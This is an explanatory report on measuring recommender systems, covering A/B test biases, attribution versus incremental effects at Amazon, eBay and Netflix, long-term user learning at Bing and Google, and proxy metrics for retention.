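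Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, argues that this flaw is widespread in industry and demonstrates it in a simulation. Five learning methods chose among 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%. When all five learned from pooled data, methods that always showed the item with the best record did very well. When each method learned only from its own data, Thompson sampling, which shows uncertain items more often to learn about them, did best. A method that sometimes chose at random rose from last place with pooled data to second. The simulation shows that pooling data can change which method wins, but not how often this happens in practice, because real recommenders have far more items and competing models usually differ less.

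Models can also share data indirectly. Even if neither model retrains during the test, both may use item embeddings that the company keeps updating with everyone's clicks.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this bias in a recommender with millions of users. The company running it assigned whole countries to a version that promoted recently published items. People in countries that kept the old version also engaged more with recent items, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of countries that had the new version. This is a correlation across countries, so other similarities between them could explain part of it.

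Sharing data between the models can change which one wins the test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves for several standard learning methods that whether this happens depends on why the worse model is worse. If the worse model experiments too much, it still loses, because its experiments lower only its own results. If it experiments too little, it can win by learning from the other model's experiments, as in the video app.

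Companies usually start a test with a small share of users and then increase it. Li and colleagues use this increase to check whether the test has favored the wrong model. If the new model keeps beating the old one but average results across both groups get worse as more users receive it, the old model is probably better. The check takes little extra work, though a company would have to rule out a seasonal fall in demand.

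Preventing the problem costs more.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Each model trains only on its own group's data | Less training data, and more computing and storage |
| Separate users and items | Each group also sees only its own share of the items | Less data and a smaller catalogue |
| Clusters | Similar users, such as those in one country, get the same model | Less precision, and some influence between clusters |
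| Switchback | All users alternate between the models over time | One model's effects carry over into the other's turn |
| Weighted training | Each model gives less weight to data it would probably not have collected itself | The company must know how likely each model was to show each item |

Training each model only on data from its own users is the most direct solution, but it can be unfair. If only 5% of users have the new model, it trains on only 5% of the data. The company can compare it with a copy of the old model trained on an equally small group and leave everyone else out of the analysis. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, separating both users and items generally removed the most bias and using clusters removed the least, but clusters did not add a new bias from lack of data. According to Jeunen, companies still pool data because pooling is simpler, models need a lot of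 data, and businesses often care more about improving a metric than about measuring the improvement exactly.

Groups can also compete for the same stock or money. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $1,000 a day, and either model would spend all of it if used for everyone. In the test, the new model spends faster and uses $600 before the money runs out, leaving $400 for the old one. The new model appears to bring in 50% more revenue, but a full launch would bring in nothing extra. The same problem affects hotel bookings, since a room booked by a guest in one group is unavailable to the other. An advertising platform can avoid it by giving each group half of every advertiser's budget, although models may behave differently with small budgets. A booking site cannot easily do the same when a hotel has only one room left.

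Friends usually make a good model look less effective than it is. If the new model finds a video that someone sends to a friend in the other group, the old model gets credit for the friend's viewing. Putting friends in the same group reduces this but makes the test less precise, because people in a cluster tend to behave alike. For clusters of m users, where r is the correlation between two users in the same cluster, the required sample grows by a factor of

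1 + (m − 1)r

Even with a correlation of 0.01, clusters of 1,000 people need 11 times as many users as an ordinary test.

### When the metrics disagree

Suppose a shop tests a new ranker with a million users in each group. It has chosen revenue per user as its deciding metric and will accept at most a 2% rise in the number of users who complain.

| Metric | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users who click | +3% | +1.8% to +4.2% |
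| Revenue per user | +0.1% | −1.8% to +2.0% |
| Users who complain | +6% | +2.1% to +9.9% |

Under these rules, the shop should not launch. The rise in clicks is clear but does not count, because a shop earns nothing from a click that leads to no order. The test found no clear change in revenue, though a loss or gain of more than 1% is still possible. Even the low end of the interval for the rise in complaints is above the limit.

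A combined metric would put a price on each complaint. If 1,000 users bring in $2,000 and make 5 complaints, the new ranker adds an estimated $2 in revenue and 0.3 complaints. It is better overall if a complaint costs less than about $6.70 in staff time and lost customers. But the interval for the change in revenue runs from a loss of $36 to a gain of $40, so the result is inconclusive at any plausible price. A combined metric makes the trade-off explicit, but it is still noisy if any of its large components is.

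The guardrail result is clearer, and the complaints may show what to fix. If most concern one seller whose products the new ranker promotes, the shop can correct that and run a new test with enough users to detect the revenue gain it hopes for.

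## How much of what a recommender is credited with did it cause?

An A/B test between two models shows how much better one is than the other, but not what either adds compared with having no recommender. Companies often estimate that added value by attribution, counting the sales or views that followed a click on a recommendation. The incremental effect includes only the sales or views that would not have occurred without the recommender. It can be much smaller than the attributed total, because a good recommender suggests things people were already likely to look for.

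Suppose a shop hides its recommendations from a random half of its visitors and gets the following orders. The example ignores differences due to chance.

| | Recommendations shown | Recommendations hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Orders after a click on a recommendation | 300 | 0 |
| Orders through search and other routes | 700 | 950 |
| All orders | 1,000 | 950 |

Suppose attribution credits a recommender with 300 of a shop's 1,000 orders, but the recommender caused only 50 of them. The other 250 buyers would have found something to buy without it. If each order earns $10, the recommender seems to bring in $3,000 but adds only $500. If the shop spent $1,000 on it, the shop would lose $500 while believing it had tripled its investment.

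The credited share can also rise when sales do not. If the shop moves its recommendations to the top of the page and 100 more buyers click on them instead of searching, the share rises to 40% with no extra orders. Attribution can miss sales that a recommender caused, as it apparently did at the online grocer mentioned earlier.

### Credited shares and experiments without recommendations

The best-known figures for the value of recommenders are the shares of sales, clicks or viewing credited to them. Jannach and Jugovac cite a 2006 statement by Amazon's chief executive that about 35% of sales came from cross-selling, and a report that recommendations received 60% of clicks on YouTube's home screen. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that Netflix's recommender "influences choice" for about 80% of hours streamed, with search accounting for the rest. *Recommendation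 Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) still cites that share and applies it to the 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of 2026.

Almost everything on Netflix's homepage is a recommendation, so the 80% figure mostly describes how people reach a title. It does not mean they would watch 80% less without the recommender.

The most direct way to measure a recommender's effect is to hide recommendations from some users at random. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) describes a month-long experiment of this kind, run in 2012 on 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. Jannach and Jugovac report a larger effect in a test at an online DVD retailer, where recommendations based on past purchases raised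 sales by 35%, although those based on page views brought no significant gain. They also mention a bookshop whose revenue fell by 17% when it temporarily removed its recommender, but this compares different periods, so the season may explain part of the fall.

### Amazon's recommendation clicks

Few companies want to switch off their recommenders, and outside researchers cannot do it. Sharma, Hofman and Watts looked instead for events that had nearly the same effect as an experiment. They had the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their data. The records covered 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages over nine months from September 2013. Amazon's web addresses include a code for the link a visitor followed, which showed that about 30% of the visits came through recommendations.

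Many of those visitors might have arrived anyway. Someone looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might otherwise have searched for one. Sharma and colleagues therefore divide clicks on a recommendation, r, into causal clicks and convenience clicks:

r = ρ(v − v′) + σv′

Here v is the number of visits to the first product's page, and v′ is the number of those visits that could have led to the recommended product even without the recommendation. σ is the rate at which they would have done so, and ρ is the rate at which the recommendation produces clicks from the remaining visits. Nobody can observe v′. But if v suddenly jumps while interest in the recommended product stays the same, v′ should stay the same too, and all the extra clicks are causal:

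ρ = (change in r) ÷ (change in v)

Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on recommendations. A celebrity praises it on television, and the next day it gets 600 visits and 27 recommendation clicks. The 500 extra visits bring 15 extra clicks, so ρ is 3%. At that rate, the recommendations cause only 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day.

The researchers searched for days when a product had at least five times its usual traffic, and found 4,774 such jumps. They then checked the visits that reached the recommended products through search or other direct routes. If an author's television appearance raised interest in all of the author's books, for example, direct visits to the other books would jump too, and the method would fail. The researchers dropped cases in which these direct visits varied by more than 30% of the size of the jump, which left 4,314.

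In these cases, ρ was about 3%, and recommendations caused only about a quarter of the clicks they received. If the same were true of all Amazon's recommendations, they would have caused about 8% of page visits, although 30% of visits passed through them. That is within the range from the Latin American experiment, though the sites differ and the agreement may be partly luck. The one-quarter estimate covers only the recommendations listed under "Customers who bought this also bought".

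Sharma and colleagues consider a quarter an upper limit, because people would probably search more if all recommendations disappeared. That limit depends on the visitors who arrive during a jump being as open to recommendations as everyone else. People who come for one much-discussed product may browse less, which would make the estimate too low. The requirement of steady direct traffic would also make it too low, since it favours products whose recommendations interest few people. The data cover page views but not purchases, which Amazon encrypts, so they cannot show how much of the 35% of sales was incremental.

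Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) analyzed the same records again in *Split-door criterion*, this time without needing a jump in visits. They searched for 15-day periods when visits to a product rose and fell independently of direct visits to the product recommended beside it. If the same people wanted both products, the two series should move together. When they don't, the recommendation is more likely to have caused the clicks from one product to the other.

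More than 7,000 of about 114,000 combinations of products and periods passed a strict test of independence. Their click-through rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% across all combinations, which again implies that nearly three-quarters of the clicks would have happened anyway. The share ranged from 50% to 80% across product categories. The second method covers a wider range of products, but it uses the same data as the first, so it does not independently confirm the result. It also assumes that whatever makes people want a recommended product will bring at least some of them to it directly.

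A convenience click may still save the shopper time searching. Someone who values that time could reasonably want the recommendation even if it adds nothing to the shop's traffic.

### eBay's search advertisements

Advertising has the same problem, and there each unnecessary click costs money. eBay paid search engines to show its ads to people who searched for certain words. These people often intend to buy already, so a company that credits its ads with every purchase that follows a click will overestimate their effect. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) measured the effect with large field experiments at eBay. The returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested, and ads on searches for eBay's own brand had no measurable short-term benefit.

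Someone who searches for a brand name such as "eBay" is probably already on the way to that company's site, and without the ad can click on the ordinary search result. Suppose a company pays $500 for 1,000 such clicks, and the people who click bring in $2,000 of profit before the cost of the ad. Attribution shows a return of four dollars for every dollar spent. If 950 of the 1,000 people would have come anyway and spend as much as the rest, the ad caused only $100 of the profit, and the company lost $400 on it.

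A company doesn't pay per click for a recommender on its own site, so overestimating the recommender's effect does less immediate damage. But the company may then give it space that would be better used for something else, or keep paying for improvements that only shift clicks from one part of the page to another.

### Netflix's model of viewing

Netflix can't easily compare its homepage with one that has no recommendations, because little would be left on the page. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) instead built a model of what people choose to watch and used it to simulate other recommenders. They estimated the model from 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million US users, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles.

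The model assumes that each day a user watches either one title or nothing. The appeal of title j to user i on day t is

u = A·B + β + ε

B is the title's embedding, which the model learns from who watches it. A is the user's embedding that day, which the model calculates from the user's viewing history. Their product is high when the title suits the user. The bonus β applies only if Netflix recommends the title, and it depends on the title and on how prominent its place on the page is. ε is random variation. Under the standard assumption about ε, the probability of watching a title is

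P(j) = e^(A·B + β) ÷ (1 + the sum of the same term for every title)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing.

Suppose there are only two titles, a film with a term of 0.2 and a series with a term of 0.3, and recommending the film triples its term to 0.6.

| Choice | No recommendation | Film recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.2 ÷ 1.5 = 13% | 0.6 ÷ 1.9 = 32% |
| Series | 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 20% | 0.3 ÷ 1.9 = 16% |
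| Nothing | 1 ÷ 1.5 = 67% | 1 ÷ 1.9 = 53% |

Attribution would credit the recommendation with all of the film's viewing, or 32 percentage points. The recommendation increased the film's viewing by only 18 points, and 4 of those came from viewers who would otherwise have watched the series, so the chance of watching anything rose by 14 points.

The bonus is hard to separate from taste because Netflix recommends a title to people who are likely to enjoy it. They would watch it more than others do even if recommendations had no effect. The model compares users who look alike in the data that the recommender uses but received different recommendations. Some of these differences are random, because Netflix varies what it shows in order to learn about users' preferences. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), the company routinely runs subtle experiments that randomise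 parts of the homepage.

Zielnicki and colleagues treat the remaining differences as random. If the recommender responded to something about users' tastes that the model left out, the estimated effect of a recommendation would include part of the effect of those tastes. The researchers got similar bonuses when they estimated the model on data from a randomised experiment, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

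They also used that experiment to check the model's predictions. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million users each saw more titles from one category, such as films or scripted shows, in place of a random selection of other titles. The researchers measured where the viewing went, using the diversion ratio:

diversion to title k = (change in viewing of k) ÷ (viewing lost by the titles shown less)

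If the titles that Netflix showed less lost 100 views and one series gained 30, the diversion ratio for that series is 0.3. The researchers then estimated the model on the control group alone and simulated the eight changes. The predicted and measured ratios had a correlation of 0.86 and an R² of 0.73.

This is good evidence that the model captures how people switch between titles when the homepage changes a little. The changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine experiments, but replacing the whole recommender would be a much bigger change.

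### What other recommenders would achieve

The simulations kept the number of recommendations the same but chose the titles differently. Matrix factorisation is an older personalisation method that predicts each user's interest from patterns in what many users have watched. Engagement here is the probability that a user plays anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing, so it rises when a few titles account for more of the viewing.

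| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Netflix would keep 84% of its current engagement even if it recommended titles at random, which makes it hard to read the 80% figure as the recommender's contribution. The other 16% estimates what Netflix gains by choosing titles well rather than at random. It doesn't measure the effect of removing recommendations altogether, since users would still have a homepage full of titles. Matrix factorisation achieves three-quarters of the gain, and newer methods add the rest.

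Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger, because people would come to trust a worse recommender less and the model holds that trust constant. But they used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation. A well-tuned version might do better, in which case the 4% would overstate how much the newer methods add.

The researchers also asked why people watch a title more when Netflix recommends it to them than an average user would without a recommendation. They split the difference into three parts:

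- Selection (51.3%): the users Netflix chooses would watch the title more anyway.
- Exposure (6.8%): recommending a title to an average user makes that user more likely to watch it.
- Targeting (41.9%): the chosen users respond more to the recommendation than an average user would.

Exposure roughly triples an average user's chance of watching. If that chance is 0.1% without a recommendation, it is about 0.3% with one. If this rise of 0.2 points is 6.8% of the whole difference, the whole difference is about 2.9 points, and exposure doesn't account for the other 2.7.

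| Chance of watching the title | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Users Netflix chooses | 1.61% | 3.04% |

Of 10,000 users recommended the title, 304 would watch it, but 161 of those would have watched it without the recommendation. The recommendation caused the other 143 views of the title, and some of those viewers would otherwise have watched something else on Netflix.

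Targeting accounts for most of the causal effect of recommendations. Its effect is strongest for moderately popular titles, because hits already appeal to almost everyone and the most obscure titles may have too small an audience to target well. Selection, exposure and targeting would be about equally important if the recommender used matrix factorisation.

The size of the targeting effect depends partly on the model's form. A title's bonus is the same for every user, but the formula makes it raise the chance of watching more for someone who starts at 1% than for someone who starts at 0.1%. That people who already like a title respond more is therefore largely an assumption of the model, and the split does not test it separately.

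Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. They decline to make precise claims about how much recommendations benefit users. A bonus could arise because a recommendation told someone about a good film or just because it made the film easy to get to, and the model cannot separate these two effects.

### What two months of improvements added

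Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees during the project, measured a smaller change with a randomised holdback experiment. It covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced, including new ranking models and different weights for plays and ratings in training.

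| Measure | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Days with a play | +0.21% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Positive ratings | +0.57% |

Because Netflix assigned users at random, these effects are incremental and can be estimated without a model of taste. They apply to two months of updates, not to the recommender as a whole. Aridor and colleagues point out that the rise in days with a play is about 5% of the loss that the earlier study predicted from a return to matrix factorisation. That is a lot for two months, because if the 4% had built up evenly over ten years, each two-month period would have added about 0.07%. This gives only a rough idea of the pace, however, because it compares a measured effect with a simulated one.

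The experiment also shows how attribution can exaggerate an improvement. The share of viewing sessions whose first play came from a recommendation rose by 0.5%. If the share of all plays that came from recommendations rose by the same amount, the number of plays credited to recommendations rose by about 1.1%, nearly twice as much as total plays. Some of the increase in credited plays would then have come from people who previously used search or another route.

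Users gave more positive ratings in total, but the share of their plays that they rated positively fell slightly. The share they watched for at least 30 minutes also fell slightly, while the shares for 15 and 45 minutes did not change significantly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were of titles that people liked enough to try but less than their usual choices.

Suppose someone plays ten titles a month and likes five. A better recommender leads them to try an eleventh, which they have a 40% chance of liking. The expected number of titles they like rises from 5 to 5.4, but the expected share of played titles they like falls from 50% to 49%, even though the original ten are no worse.

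In both groups, the more titles people had already played, the less likely they were to rate the next one positively or keep watching it, which fits this explanation. An improvement that leads people to play more titles should therefore lower the average.

But the new recommender could also have made people's usual choices slightly worse. To check, the researchers compared the two groups' ratings at the same point in the sequence, such as each person's 20th title. More people reach that point with the new recommender, and nobody knows which of them would have stopped earlier with the old one. If 1,010 people reach it with the new recommender and 1,000 in an equally large control group, the researchers can make the comparison twice, first without the ten highest ratings from the 1,010 and then without the ten lowest. The true difference for people who would have reached that point with either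 recommender should lie between the two results. For Netflix, this range did not consistently show whether the choices had become better or worse.

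## Does a gain measured in two weeks last?

A bug in an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing once gave people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and the bug seemed to help with both.

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people who did not find what they wanted had to search again, and that they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the results. A shop that raises its prices can likewise earn more for a while and then lose its customers.

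The researchers located the error by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the company sets the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and queries per session can show an effect. More sessions per user is a good sign, because satisfied people come back. More queries per session usually means that people are struggling, although fewer can mean that they gave up.

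Suppose people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. If a bug cuts sessions to 9.8 but raises queries per session to 2.3, total queries rise by 13% to 22.5, even though people come back less often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the metric it uses to decide experiments.

Kohavi and colleagues inferred the long-term harm of this bug rather than measuring it. But they describe another bug that gave users a very bad experience, and three months later those users had still not fully returned to their earlier behaviour.

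Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely, even in a long test. A longer test normally gives a more precise result because more users join it, but here the differences between users' session counts grow faster than the average count, which cancels the benefit. Over 31 days, the precision of Bing's estimates changed by less than 10%. To detect a smaller effect, Bing needs to include more users each day instead of running the test longer.

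The same paper gives some reason to trust short tests. The researchers found no experiment in which a significant gain became a significant loss, or the reverse, as users got used to a change. Most apparent trends in the first few days were due to chance. Even if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that contains 95% of results after 21 days. At Bing, then, a two-week result was usually a fair guide to the same metric later, and choosing the wrong metric was a greater risk.

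### How Google measured what users learn

Advertising is an important exception. A search engine can raise its revenue this week by showing more ads, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them. Google's search advertising team calls this ads blindness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines the long-term effect of a change as its final impact after launch, once users have adapted to it.

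Comparing the first and last weeks of a long test does not isolate this learning, because the immediate effect of extra ads also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. These variations can be larger than the learning itself. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that correcting for the variations with a statistical model was basically impossible, so they changed the experiment.

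Its solution was to add a "post-period" after the test, in which both groups see the same version again. Suppose one group sees 10 ads per user each week and the other sees 12, and the extra ads are as good as the rest.

| | Ads per user | Clicks per ad | Clicks per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of ads, throughout | 10 | 5% | 0.50 |
| More ads, first week | 12 | 5% | 0.60 |
| More ads, after three months | 12 | 4% | 0.48 |
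| Same users in the post-period | 10 | 4% | 0.40 |

The extra ads raise clicks by 20% in the first week but lower them by 4% after three months. After the test, everyone sees 10 ads, so the immediate effect is gone. The remaining difference, 4% against 5%, must come from what the second group learned during the test.

A post-period can measure users' learning only after the test ends. To track the learning during the test, Google adds another group, which it redraws at random every day. People in this group see the extra ads for one day and the usual number on almost all other days. That day, they see the same version as the long-term group, so a difference in clicks between the two groups reflects what they saw before.

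Google used this method to track 10 changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

learned change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−rt))

The same learning rate, r, fitted all 10 changes reasonably well. If half the learning took 60 days, for example, a two-week test would capture only 15% of the total.

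These studies found that smartphone users learned strongly from the ads they saw, and led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figure. In 2011, Google also changed the formula that ranks ads in its auctions to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad.

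Google identifies users by browser cookies, so the results could partly reflect something peculiar to people who keep their cookies for months. Hohnhold and colleagues think this unlikely because ad quality predicted what people learned, and there is no obvious reason it would predict an error caused by cookies. The experiments also can't show how advertisers would respond to a change. Each study takes about three months, so Google had few from which to build a model that predicts learning in advance.

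### Notifications

A notification can bring someone back to an app but also annoy them enough that they later turn notifications off. Suppose an app sends 1,000 people an extra notification every day, which brings 50 extra visits a day. Each day, two of them turn all notifications off, and from then on each makes one fewer visit a day than they otherwise would. A two-week test shows an average gain of 35 visits a day. By day 25 the daily gain has disappeared, and after day 49 the app has lost more visits in total than it gained.

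Instagram substantially reduced the number of notifications it sent without losing engagement, according to Meta (2022). It had previously chosen which notifications to send with a model that predicted click-through rate, which favours people who would have opened the app anyway. A new model instead targeted the users and notifications for which sending would make the most difference. Since engagement did not decline, many of the earlier notifications had probably added little.

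A later system also makes notifications less repetitive, for example by ranking those about the same author lower. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that the system significantly reduced the number of daily notifications and raised CTR. The rise in CTR is weaker evidence than the stable engagement in the earlier case, because CTR goes up whenever a system stops sending notifications that few people click.

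### Proxies for retention and the surrogate index

Few teams can run every test for three months, and effects on retention are usually too small to detect anyway. Suppose 2% of subscribers cancel each month and a new ranker reduces this to 1.99%. By the usual sample-size rule, a test needs about 31 million subscribers in each group to detect that difference.

Companies therefore look for a proxy that responds more readily to changes but still moves in the same direction as retention. Netflix's researchers regard total engagement and the variety of what people watch as strong proxies, because both correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention, according to Zielnicki and colleagues. (Whether retention itself shows that users benefit is a separate question.)

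Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term proxies into one forecast of a long-term outcome. A company first fits a formula to past data, for example to predict whether people renew after a year from what they watched in their first month. It then applies the formula to both groups in a new test. The difference between the average predictions is the estimated long-term effect. In the linear version that Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, the estimate is

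effect on retention = β₁ × (effect on proxy 1) + β₂ × (effect on proxy 2) + …

where each β is the weight of a proxy in the formula.

The estimate is correct only if the change affects retention entirely through the proxies, so that people with the same proxy values are equally likely to renew whichever version they saw. The relationship between the proxies and retention in the past data must also hold in the new test.

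Misleading headlines can break the first condition. Suppose that on a news site, subscribers who open 5 articles a week finish 4 of them, and 80% renew. Those who open 10 finish 9, and 90% renew. Each extra article opened goes with a renewal rate 2 percentage points higher. A new ranker then promotes misleading headlines, so people open more articles but don't finish many of them.

| | Old ranker | New ranker |
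|---|---|---|
| Articles opened per week | 5 | 6 |
| Articles finished per week | 4 | 3.5 |
| Renewals predicted from articles opened | 80% | 82% |
| Actual renewals | 80% | 79% |

The index predicts a gain of 2 points, but the site loses 1. An index based on finished articles would have correctly predicted the drop to 79%, since readers finish half an article fewer and each finished article counts for 2 points. But the site could not have learned from past data which proxy to use, because people who opened one more article also finished one more. It would need evidence from a change that affected opened and finished articles differently, such as an earlier test of headlines.

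### Why effects are better evidence than users

Subscribers who read more may renew more often simply because they are more interested in the news. Getting a less interested subscriber to open another article may not make them more likely to renew. A correlation between reading and renewal across subscribers cannot separate the effect of reading from the effect of interest.

Past A/B tests can show whether a gain in a short-term proxy predicts a gain in retention, because they assign users at random. Each test measures a change's effect on both the proxy and retention. If the changes that raised the proxy most also tended to raise retention most, the proxy is a useful guide to similar changes in future.

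Unfortunately, the correlation between users can creep back in through chance. If one group happens to get slightly more enthusiastic people, both the proxy and retention will look better in that group even if the change did nothing. With n users in each group,

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + 2 × (covariance between users) ÷ n

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose changes that raise clicks tend to lower retention, and the true covariance is −1 in arbitrary units. If chance adds 6 in tests with a million users per group, the measured covariance is +5, and clicks look like a good proxy for retention. With 15 million users per group, chance adds only 0.4, and the measured covariance is −0.6, which has the right sign. Adding more tests with a million users per group would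 not help, because they all have the same bias.

Bibaut and colleagues found this bias in 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each test down to a million users, the slope relating a short-term metric to a long-term one was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. They correct for the bias by estimating the covariance between users, which is easy with so many users, and subtracting its contribution. This reduced the typical error in the covariance by about 63%. They had no independent measure of the true values, so they calculated the errors relative to their own corrected estimate from the full tests.

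Past changes may also have affected retention in ways that bypass the proxy. If those effects were unrelated to the changes' effects on the proxy, the corrected slope still gives the part of the effect that passes through the proxy, but it no longer predicts the whole effect of a new change.

### Proxies learned from past tests

At Google, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, look for the proxy whose measured effect correlates best with the true effect on the long-term outcome. They call this correlation proxy quality:

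proxy quality = ρ ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. Signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests, and noise is the variance that chance adds in a single test. Noise falls as a test gets larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. In a small test, a precise proxy may be better than a noisier one that is more closely tied to retention, but this advantage shrinks as the test grows.

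| Proxy | ρ | Noise ÷ signal | Quality | Quality with 16 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely tied, noisy | 0.9 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Loosely tied, precise | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The precise proxy is better in the smaller test, but the noisy one is better in the larger test. Google's method combines several metrics, with weights that depend on the number of users.

The researchers applied it to 307 past A/B tests of a recommender, using three metrics that experts believed were relevant to long-term user satisfaction. They chose the weights using some of the tests and checked them on the others. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric changed significantly. The agreement score is the number of tests in which the metric and the long-term outcome moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, scaled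 so that the maximum is 1.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Agreement score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Metric 1 alone | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 alone | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 alone | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The new combination agreed with the long-term outcome more often than any single metric did, and it was three times as sensitive as metric 1, the single metric that came closest to it. It was only slightly better than the earlier method, and its proxy quality of 0.30 is modest. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, as the paper assumes, a proxy of that quality points in the right direction in about 60% of tests, compared with 59% for the earlier method and 50% for guessing. Many of those tests have effects close to zero, where a wrong direction matters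 little.

Netflix judges a proxy metric by how much the company's North Star metric would have gained if the proxy had decided past launches. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, estimated this gain for decision rules using 123 past tests, most of them aimed at raising engagement. Adding up the winners' measured gains would exaggerate the total, because luck helps some versions win. The researchers instead split the users in each test, using one part to choose the winner and the other to measure its gain.

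They compared the existing proxy with a new one, a weighted combination of several metrics learned from past tests. The best rule was to launch the version with the highest gain on the new proxy, as long as either proxy showed a significant gain. This would have raised the total gain by an estimated 33%. Without the split, this rule also looked far better than one that used only the new proxy, but with the split the two rules were about equal.

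The evidence for the 33% is only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and the team had also tried several other rules. Netflix adopted the new rule because the possible gain was large and the change cost little. By the time the paper appeared, the company had calculated the new proxy for 257 tests.

### When the proxy and the North Star disagree

A proxy and the metric it stands for can point in different directions in the same test. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding by a weighted average of the two:

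blended effect = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the North Star)

The weight a decreases as the test gets larger, because a larger test measures the North Star more precisely. It is higher when past tests show that the proxy is good.

Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests of 50 new versions. The proxy was clicks, and the North Star metric was plays, which are more closely tied to long-term engagement. About 60% of the versions changed clicks significantly, compared with 25% for plays.

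| Users in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (the median) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | About 10% | About 90% |

The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size in the data. That return was calculated with a model rather than measured after a launch, and plays are only a step towards retention.

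Chou's simulations also show that if a team relies on a proxy alone, running a larger test makes the team more likely to launch a change that has no effect on the North Star. The only exception is when the true effects on the two metrics are perfectly correlated. The risk grows because a larger test can detect a smaller real rise in clicks, even if nothing else improves.

Chou finds that a company with a limited number of users should run more, smaller tests if it has a good proxy, and fewer, larger tests if its proxy is poor.

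All these methods rely on future changes resembling past ones, so a company still needs some long tests to check its proxies. Netflix periodically runs holdbacks for this purpose. Aridor and colleagues say their 60-day holdback helped confirm that improvements Netflix had first tested individually had stable and persistent effects. However, they assume that people's response to a recommendation did not change during those 60 days. If people take longer than that to gain or lose trust in a recommender, Netflix would need a longer holdback to see the effect.

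## Do clicks and time spent show what users value?

A company can use past tests to find short-term metrics that predict retention, but people may keep coming back without being better off. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. A company that ranks posts by expected clicks or watch time relies on revealed preferences because it treats each choice as a sign that the user values the item.

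### The case for engagement

Clicks and time spent can reflect what users value because people choose what to click and can close a feed they dislike. Engagement data are also plentiful. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan criticise the reliance on engagement in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), but they accept that satisfaction surveys generally produce orders of magnitude less data. Better recommendations should also increase use, since people who find more films they like have more reason to watch. At Netflix, two months of improvements raised both plays and the number of positive ratings.

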